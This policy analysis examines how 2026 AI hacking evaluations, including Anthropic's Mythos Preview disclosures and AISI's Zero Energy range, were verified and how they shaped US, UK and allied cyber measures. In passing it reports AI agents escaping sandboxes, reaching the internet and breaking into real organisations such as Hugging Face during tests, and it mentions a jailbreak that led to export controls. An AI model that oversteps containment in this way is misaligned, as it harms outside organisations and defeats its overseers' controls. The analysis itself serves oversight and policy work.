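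The ledger is a separate set of commitments, with longer hashes and a different document format. Opening a ledger entry doesn't open an April hash, even if both concern the same flaw. For example, the ledger now lists a flaw in Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines, that resembles an unidentified flaw in the April post. Only the original April document could confirm they are the same.

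Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has audited the ledger twice. In early June, he counted 27 fixed flaws with published details (*Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). Another ten had passed the 90-day deadline, but Anthropic hadn't revealed them. The ledger also lacked the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had showcased in April, though Anthropic has since added it.

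Around the start of September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 fixed flaws among the ledger's 2,736 entries, or about 7%. By November the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries, but the dashboard did not show how many had been opened. If Anthropic had opened 404 by then, twice Garrity's count, outsiders could still have checked the contents of fewer than 6%.

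Garrity also noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 entries, more than it had marked as fixed, and questioned its claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. But Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the report produces a new hash, so the number of withdrawals is weak evidence of how many reports were false.

His other objection, that Anthropic's public totals disagree, is harder to dismiss. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws when the ledger listed only 202. The usual wait between a patch and publication could account for much of this gap, but it doesn't explain why one list contained 70 public vulnerability records and another 82. Readers can't rely on the public record until Anthropic explains the discrepancy.

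### Checks that don't depend on publication

A confidential briefing lets officials see an exploit for an unpatched vulnerability. They can ask how many attempts it took and have their own specialists run it, but the public has to trust that they did. Officials may also act before anyone has compared the result with those of other models, as the Amazon report showed.

Companies with access to the model can provide a partial check on such briefings. Techzine reports that Glasswing partners had asked for confidentiality because they feared becoming targets, and that Anthropic later loosened the agreements. Partners may now share findings with regulators, maintainers, the media and the public if they follow responsible disclosure standards. They can now more easily say publicly that the model disappointed them, although those that want to keep their access may still hesitate.

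Testing by a government institute is stronger evidence, because the institute chooses the tasks and has nothing to sell. AISI found that Mythos Preview was "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving quickly. This supported Anthropic's general claim about the model's hacking ability but didn't verify the thousands of zero-days, because AISI used its own puzzles and simulated networks. An institute's result applies only to the version it tested, and AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed considerably with a newer checkpoint.

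Maintainers are in the best position to judge an individual flaw because they know how people use the program and whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received five reports from Mythos Preview. One described a low-severity vulnerability, another described an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms.

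Maintainers' judgements also matter for Anthropic's claims about severity. By November, the company's outside reviewers had rated 1,868 findings, and their overall agreement with the model was 88%, almost the same as in April. The breakdown below, calculated from Anthropic's figures, is less reassuring:

| Claude's rating | Findings | Reviewers gave the same rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Critical | 302 | 56% |
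| High | 1,128 | 96% |
| Medium | 404 | 91% |
| Low | 34 | 79% |

The overall figure is high mainly because most findings are in the "high" category, where the reviewers and Claude nearly always agreed. In the most severe category, "critical", they agreed only slightly more than half the time. The reviewers rated 189 findings critical, while Claude rated 302 critical. Anthropic's April estimate of over a thousand more critical flaws relied on Claude's ratings being correct, so it was probably too high.

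Maintainers disagreed with the model even more. Of the findings that both had rated, Claude called 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers called 51.3% critical or high, according to Garrity. Part of the difference comes from rules that vary between projects, and maintainers may also underrate flaws in their own code. But the gap is large, so policymakers should not treat a model's count of severe flaws as confirmed by maintainers.

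### Was Mythos Preview overhyped?

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had exaggerated. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* found that cybersecurity experts agreed the model's abilities mattered, but that some didn't believe the most alarming claims. The day after the announcement, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, published *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that the test had been easier than a real attack because sandboxing was off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that the model was only incrementally better than other recent ones.

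He was right about the sandbox in the Firefox test. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview has also escaped sandboxes with the defences on, so its best answer would have been the two browser exploit chains. But by July it had not revealed what was behind the hashes for those chains, so outsiders couldn't check them. The independent ExploitBench results are better evidence, because Mythos Preview completed far more exploits than GPT-5.5 when the V8 engine's defences were on.

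Epoch AI tested the claim that progress was only incremental by combining about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and comparing each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Epoch AI also found that part of the disagreement arose because some early comparisons had used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

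A later argument for Marcus's side seems to contradict this, but it relies on scores for general capability, while the seven-month lead is on cyber tests alone. According to clawdbytes (2026), a blog that summarised one of Marcus's posts, the writer Ramez Naam put Anthropic's internal capability scores on the same scale as Epoch AI's public ones and found Mythos Preview on trend with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A model can be unremarkable overall and still be far ahead at writing exploits, and the cyber results matter more for cyber policy.

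According to the same blog, Marcus thinks much of the gain came from tools such as code interpreters and test software, not from a larger model. Even if that is true, attackers can use those tools too. The tools also can't easily explain the Firefox result, because Anthropic had already run the same experiment with Opus 4.6.

### Finding flaws with smaller models

The argument that the results were hyped is much stronger for finding flaws than for exploiting them. AISLE, which sells its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, gave small, cheap open-weight models the code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Another small model worked out the core of the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw.

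This test left out the hardest part of the search, because AISLE had already picked out the relevant code. Detection rates mean little without a false-alarm count, since a model that called all code vulnerable would also score eight out of eight. The obvious control is to show each model the patched code and see whether it stops reporting the flaw.

AISLE then tried a more realistic test in *System Over Model*, using a program that scans a codebase without being told where to look. The program repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw using small models, and it found new FreeBSD bugs that the maintainers confirmed. AISLE published the program so that others could try to repeat the result. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran it on about 50 files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, although a second run qualified that result. Small models can evidently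 find such flaws, but perhaps not every time, and a buyer would need to know how many runs and false alarms to expect.

*“Mythos” at Home, and It's Called AISLE* makes a broader comparison using only public advisories and the credit that maintainers gave for each discovery. Fort, who wrote it, is AISLE's founder and has an obvious interest in the outcome, but anyone can check those records. They show which company found the most publicly credited flaws, but that total depends on how much the company spent and how quickly it reported flaws, as well as on its models.

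Spending also makes the evidence in Anthropic's favour harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that serious published vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for Glasswing, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. At curl, where developers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview added very little.

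A fair test would give an older model and Mythos Preview the same code and the same budget. Anthropic's crash ladder comes close, and its results suggest that Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 much less at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI similarly thinks that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage there is mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter.

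Anthropic's account is closer to this than the headlines were. Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that existing models were "extremely competent at finding vulnerabilities" but much less effective at creating exploits. Cheng and colleagues later explained that they had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. AISLE's replications don't test that ability. The Decoder notes that two replication reports did not settle whether Mythos Preview still had an edge in building exploits, but suggested that the gap would probably close.

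### What a commercial interest can show

Two months after the announcement, Marcus pointed out in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after its warnings, that no catastrophe had followed, and that the company was now selling a version with guardrails. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against the warning, because only about 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview and they were using it for defence. Selling a version with guardrails doesn't contradict the warning either, if the guardrails work.

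Anthropic's financial interest is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't prove that they are false. Most of the critics also have something to sell. AISLE benefits if customers believe that cheap models are enough, and VulnCheck sells data for deciding which flaws to fix first. Rejecting claims because of a commercial interest would mean rejecting AISLE's results as well as Anthropic's.

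An organization's interests can show where its claims are likely to be inflated. Anthropic benefits when the flaws its model finds sound severe, and outside reviewers and maintainers disagreed with the model most about severity. AISLE benefits when small models look capable, so its critics should ask first about false alarms.

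## What governments and other laboratories did with the evidence

Governments adopted many AI and cyber security measures in 2026, and red-team results preceded nearly all of them. This timing is weak evidence that the results influenced the measures, because major results came out so often that a decision made for some other reason would usually have followed one closely too.

### A test for influence

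A finding probably influenced a decision if it meets four conditions:

1. The people who made the decision cite the finding, or somebody confirms that they had seen it.
2. They decided soon after learning of it and hadn't already settled on the same thing.
3. The measure addresses what the finding showed.
4. Other causes, such as real attacks, lobbying or rivalry, explain the decision less well.

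The hypothetical furniture maker might turn on automatic updates a week after the NCSC's advice on Zero Energy. If the board quoted the advice in its minutes, the advice probably influenced the decision. But if the company's insurer had demanded automatic updates a month earlier, the advice probably changed little, even though the company acted soon after it and did what it recommended. A finding may also explain why a government acted but not why it chose a particular rule, so the finding's influence on each part of a measure has to be checked separately.

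### Why Washington wrote an order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The full text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), names no model and cites no test, and mentions only "new national security considerations". The House Republican Policy Committee, which didn't write the order, published a summary also titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It warns that models can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human input. Red teams had measured these same abilities.

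Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes the executive order as a response to new models, particularly Mythos Preview. Mondaq's legal analysis, *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, also names OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had worked with several departments for ten weeks while they developed the approach behind the order. That work would have started about two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic has reasons to present itself as influential, but the timing is consistent with its account.

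The order also went against the administration's previous policy. Trump had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office, and Mondaq notes that his administration had consistently resisted proposals that might hold back AI. Evidence about hacking is therefore the most plausible reason for the change.

Lobbying better explains some of the executive order's details. The White House abruptly postponed signing a nearly identical order in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The text it eventually signed closely matches a draft that Politico published on 22 May, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). The main change was to how long the government could have a model before the developer gave it to anyone else. The draft allowed up to 90 days and some industry officials wanted 14, according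 to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser, called this change a "game changer" because developers could take part without delaying their releases. No published red-team result shows that 30 days is a better limit than 14 or 90, so the choice more likely reflects commercial pressure.

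### Who has to do what

The main American measures of 2026 placed very different obligations on developers:

| Measure | Who it covers | What it asks of developers | Legally binding on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June | Federal agencies, and developers of "covered frontier models" | Give the government early access to these models | No |
| Export controls, June | Anthropic | Cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Yes, until the government lifted them |
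| Testing framework, August | Developers that choose to take part | Follow an unpublished process for early access and testing | No |
| Accord, September | Six companies | Set up internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |

Officials imposed the only binding measure at short notice, on the basis of a single jailbreak report. An order issued ten days earlier had ruled out using its testing provisions to create a mandatory licence. Developers would probably consider this when deciding whether to join the voluntary scheme. Mondaq expects participation to be nearly mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks reputational damage and national security scrutiny.

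The June order does bind federal agencies. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, which is meant to coordinate scans for software flaws so that organisations don't get in each other's way. The clearinghouse is also meant to confirm which flaws are real, prioritise fixes and coordinate the distribution of patches. Companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily, and Anthropic promised to join.

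This part of the order addresses the evidence well. By May, maintainers were already far behind on Anthropic's reports, and many findings had needed checking or turned out to be duplicates. A clearinghouse could reduce the duplication and help maintainers decide what to fix first, but it can't write patches for volunteers who have no time. The original problem remained in November, when most of the reported flaws still had no patch. The clearinghouse can't be judged on that figure, because Anthropic also sends reports directly to maintainers.

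The order also instructs the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, to make defensive tools easier to get for organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These tools can include covered frontier models where appropriate. Other provisions expand the hiring of security specialists and direct prosecutors to prioritise cases where somebody used AI to break into a computer. These measures are sensible responses to more capable attackers, but a government worried about ordinary cybercrime might have adopted them too.

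### Which models count as covered

A model is "covered" if its hacking abilities exceed a threshold set through a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final say to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

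Under the order, developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners". This is earlier than the review before public release that news reports often describe. If a new model were shared in the same way as Mythos Preview, the NSA could therefore see it before Glasswing's members did. The government could also help choose those members. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the limit.

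Sacks wrote that the framework should cover only a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not "incremental version numbers of existing models". The signed order doesn't contain that exemption, and the test results are a good reason not to add it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median time on Zero Energy was almost two-thirds shorter than GPT-6 Astra's, though its name suggests a small update. The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete Cooling Tower without getting a new name at all. A threshold based on test results would catch changes like these, which version numbers could miss.

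### A framework nobody outside can read

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, The Next Web reported. The next day, staff from companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials in Washington to review the current draft, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). This left it unclear whether the framework was finished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House still hadn't published the framework.

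The framework appeared only weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The June order had already required a framework and set the deadline, so the breach can't explain why the government was writing one. The breach may have influenced the content, but without the text, outsiders can't check this or tell whether the framework addresses the weaknesses that red teams found.

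Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. The government has a reasonable case for keeping the test tasks and the details of the threshold secret, since models might otherwise learn the answers in training, and the threshold could reveal what American intelligence considers dangerous. But those reasons don't justify hiding who tests a model, how long testing takes, what happens after a bad result or how a company can appeal. The government could publish all of that without revealing any tasks.

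In August the White House hadn't confirmed any participants or said whether any developer had agreed to submit a model, according to CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models*. But several developers were already cooperating with the government. OpenAI worked closely with it before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Forlini suggests that the framework was probably meant to formalise such arrangements. If so, it may have changed less than its announcement implied.

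### The September accord

At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on what the government calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities, create internal teams to do so, set up an independent committee to oversee those teams, and work with independent auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026).

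The companies met administration officials again on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| By | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place for those controls |
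| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the accord more useful, because outsiders can at least ask in January whether each company has hired an auditor. But the companies hire the auditors themselves, and the published milestones don't require them to release the audit results. The wording on board committees is also weak, because a company that misses the date can say it aimed to meet it.

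The White House said the internal controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This closely describes the accidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, where agents attacked real organisations during tests. It has much less to do with whether a criminal could use a model to write exploits, so the accidents fit the accord better than the capability scores do. But the White House's account of the December meeting doesn't cite the accidents, so only the sequence of events and the wording suggest that they influenced the accord.

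The evidence that red-team results influenced policy is weaker still for the Super Intelligence Force. Trump announced its formation in October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its stated purpose is to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead, a goal that rivalry explains at least as well as any red-team result.

### Britain's advice after Zero Energy

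Britain offers the clearest example of a government body acting on a test. On 1 December, the day AISI published the Zero Energy results, the NCSC responded in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, discussed the test and then gave organisations a list of things to do. The test supports some of the items better than others:

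| The NCSC's advice | What Zero Energy adds |
|---|---|
| Take systems off the internet if they don't need it, and put others behind identity checks or a company VPN | Good support, because a router error let the models reach protected services |
| Know which systems are connected and who is responsible for them | Little, because the network had no forgotten systems |
| Fix vulnerabilities within hours | Some support, but Anthropic's study of patches is better evidence |
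| Monitor continuously and respond quickly | Nothing directly, because nobody was watching the network |
| Be able to isolate and restore systems while critical services keep running | Nothing directly |
| Replace or disconnect internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and assume until then that an intruder may already be inside | Nothing directly |
| Use passkeys where possible, protect administrators' accounts, test backups and rehearse for an attack | Some support for protecting administrators' accounts, because the models obtained an administrator's password hash |

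Passkeys replace passwords with cryptographic keys stored on a user's device. They protect well against phishing, which the range couldn't test because it had no real users. The NCSC also drew on its experience of real attacks, so its list is better supported than it would be by the test alone. Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new, and Infosecurity Magazine quotes him as saying that only the urgency was. The finding therefore influenced the urgency of the NCSC's advice more than its content.

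Two of Haigh's claims do depend on recent test results. He told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, which is reasonable since no model had completed The Last Ones before April 2026. According to Help Net Security, he also considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could, by themselves, compromise some British company networks. Zero Energy makes this more plausible, but the estimate also relies on what the NCSC knows about how badly organisations protect themselves.

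In a March 2026 post, the NCSC reported that the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a simulated company network to completing more than half of it. The post, described in *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), also said that a full attempt cost about £65 and that the models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. On 4 November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. British officials were therefore using AI test results before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and were warning of such attacks before AISI published Zero Energy.

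### The prime minister and the payments ban

AISI's results also reached Prime Minister Andy Burnham before his speech on AI on 30 November, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. In the speech, he said that the world had reached a "tipping point" and that models were advancing much faster than anyone had expected. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, The Jakarta Post reports.

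The prime minister's remarks meet most of the conditions for influence. He had seen the finding, he spoke soon afterwards, and his surprise at the pace matches AISI's. But an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions had disrupted online benefit services only days earlier, so he would probably have talked about cyber security that week whatever AISI had found. Press reports called the attack AI-assisted, though the government said only that its speed and nature suggested this, according to Fakti.bg's *British regulator*. The same article reports that the NCSC had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Real attacks are therefore a serious alternative explanation for much of what Britain did that autumn.

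The test results explain very little about one large British measure, the government's plan to ban public bodies and critical infrastructure providers from paying ransoms and to make medium and large companies report ransomware attacks. A furniture maker with two hundred employees, for example, would probably have to report an attack but could still pay. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* traces the plan to a public consultation the year before. Zero Energy did not lead to the ban, although the two were announced close together. The Cabinet Office paper also announces £90 million to help small and medium-sized businesses get expert support from the NCSC.

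The government also allocated £154 million in its Budget to cyber defences, including £60 million for a "Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents. This spending is a more natural response to AI test results, but the announcement doesn't cite any. The government planned to publish the wider National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December.

### Europe and New Zealand

Unlike AISI, the European Commission has the legal power, under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, to evaluate a general-purpose model for serious risks across the Union and to request access to it. The Commission isn't publicly known to have used this power for a cyber test. If it does so now, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether it is responding to American and British results or to a recent AI-assisted attack on the Commission itself.

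Other governments have cited the evidence more directly. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* names Mythos Preview and describes Anthropic's claim that the model can find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. It also states as fact that the model has found thousands of serious vulnerabilities. This is strong evidence that Anthropic's announcement influenced official advice, but it also shows that a government can repeat a company's claim as fact before outsiders can check most of it.

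The practical guidance in NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* would be sound even if Anthropic had exaggerated. It tells organisations to assume that somebody will break in, and to keep administrators' login pages, old systems and industrial equipment off the internet where they can. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, also issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. It says that AI will transform attack and defence within months, not years.

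### Access decided in Washington

When the June export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5, companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that the suspension exposed a serious weakness in relying on another country's frontier models to defend power grids and banks, because that country's government can remove part of the defence within days.

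Woodward and Rogoyski don't think most countries can solve this by building their own frontier models, because the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. China and the United States also control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run such models. Woodward and Rogoyski instead recommend combining cheaper measures. Countries could negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, keep open-weight models as a backup and share resources with their neighbours.

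An open-weight backup would have helped in June. Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report, so a defender who had it ready could have continued that type of work. But it would have been a poor substitute for Mythos 5 on difficult flaws, and keeping a copy only helps if somebody knows how to run it safely. Losing access was also less damaging than it might sound, because defenders can install updates without a frontier model, and Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions.

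They also criticize regulators for concentrating on the terms for releasing models, when the July accidents happened because companies ran unreleased models without adequate containment. This criticism applies to the American measures. The testing provisions of the June order wouldn't have prevented those accidents, since they concern testing before a developer shares a model. The September accord addresses the problem more directly, but it relies on the developers' own controls.

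### What spread between laboratories

After Mythos Preview, several developers adopted similar precautions. The similarities don't prove that they were copying Anthropic, because some of the practices were older and competing companies were developing similar abilities:

| Practice | Before Mythos Preview | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Giving vetted users access first | OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 | OpenAI released Astra in stages, and Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first |
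| Letting government institutes test models | AISI and CAISI already tested unreleased models | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May |
| Rating the severity of jailbreaks | No shared scale for AI, only for software flaws | Anthropic published a draft in July, and the Frontier Model Forum released a similar framework in November |

Trusted access didn't start with Anthropic's demonstration. OpenAI's staged release of Astra is more likely to have been influenced by Anthropic, which had withheld Mythos Preview from the public five months earlier. But OpenAI attributed its precautions to its own tests of Astra and the Hugging Face breach, which are sufficient reasons. Anthropic's example may have made it easier for OpenAI to tell customers to wait, but nobody has confirmed this.

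Other companies were also developing similar abilities. RUSI, a British defence think tank, warned against treating Mythos as an isolated breakthrough, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and the progress that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had reported with its own system for finding vulnerabilities. Companies that face similar risks at about the same time may independently choose similar safeguards.

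The severity scale is the strongest example of a practice spreading, because the Forum's framework closely resembles Anthropic's draft and followed it within months. The export controls are a better explanation for the spread than Mythos Preview's hacking scores. Anthropic said the events around Fable 5 had shown the need for a common scale, and any developer could see that a disputed jailbreak might force its own product off the market.

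The same events probably influenced Anthropic's offer to cooperate more closely with the government. On the day officials lifted the controls, the company promised them expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. Officials could test the safeguards as well as the models, and Anthropic would provide technical staff and computing power. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic had cooperated on testing for nearly two years and might have expanded this work anyway, but the timing suggests that losing access to its own market was an incentive.

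Outside testing can spread to more laboratories even if limited release doesn't, as Moonshot AI's case shows. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the latest date Moonshot had given for releasing the weights. Moonshot later released the weights despite the weak safeguards the testers had found. The assessment may still have helped defenders prepare.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, the news agency ANI reported. An embedded evaluator could watch a test and might notice an agent reaching the internet, whereas an auditor who arrives later has to rely on records. The accord's December milestones mention external auditors but not embedded evaluators. Anthropic's agreement with METR isn't clear evidence that the company followed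 through, because it was announced before the pledge and initially covered an eight-week investigation.

### Does voluntary testing change releases?

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only four days after AISI finished testing it, and AISI published its results two weeks after the launch. This gives some support to the sceptical argument that voluntary tests mostly produce reports about decisions companies have already made. A bad enough result might have led OpenAI to delay the model, but the model's success on AISI's hardest range evidently did not.

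OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that the public model had stricter safeguards and required additional vetting for wider cyber access. That is a fair defence of the release. The capability result alone was never going to decide the release, because OpenAI had already rated the model Critical and prepared safeguards on that basis. The result had a much clearer effect on the advice the NCSC gave to possible victims.

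Outsiders would need to know how often a government test led a company to delay a model or change its safeguards to judge whether voluntary testing affects developers. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 is one example, but the government had already restricted the model, so Anthropic's response was hardly voluntary. Governments and developers could publish a yearly count of such changes without describing any exploit. If the count stayed at zero for several years, the case for mandatory testing would be much stronger.

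### Who benefits from alarming results

Alarming results can also help the companies that publish them. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that some announcements about dangerous models serve to spread fear and doubt while developers raise enormous amounts of money. New rules could favour large developers, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 0.01% of annual revenue at a company that brings in $50 billion, but 10% at one that brings in $50 million.

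This is only a modest objection to the current American measures, because the June order does not cover developers whose models fall below the threshold and only six companies signed the accord. The dispute over the 90-day review also suggests that at least some of the industry saw testing as a burden rather than protection from competitors. The objection would matter more if Congress followed Anthropic's proposal for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. Legislators could limit the problem by basing duties on test results and publicly funding the government's tests.

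Governments could also use red-team results in offensive programmes. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a tension between strengthening defences and making sophisticated attacks easier. The NSA faces this tension in its role in the review because it both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones. If it used a covered model to find a flaw in a widely used router, it could report the flaw to the manufacturer or keep it for its own operations.

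The order requires the government's access to come with appropriate rules on use and confidentiality. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether those rules stop the NSA from using a developer's model, or flaws found with it, for spying. There is no public evidence that the NSA has done this under the framework. The clearinghouse could reduce suspicion by publishing how many flaws government testers find, how many they report to maintainers and how long they wait before reporting them.
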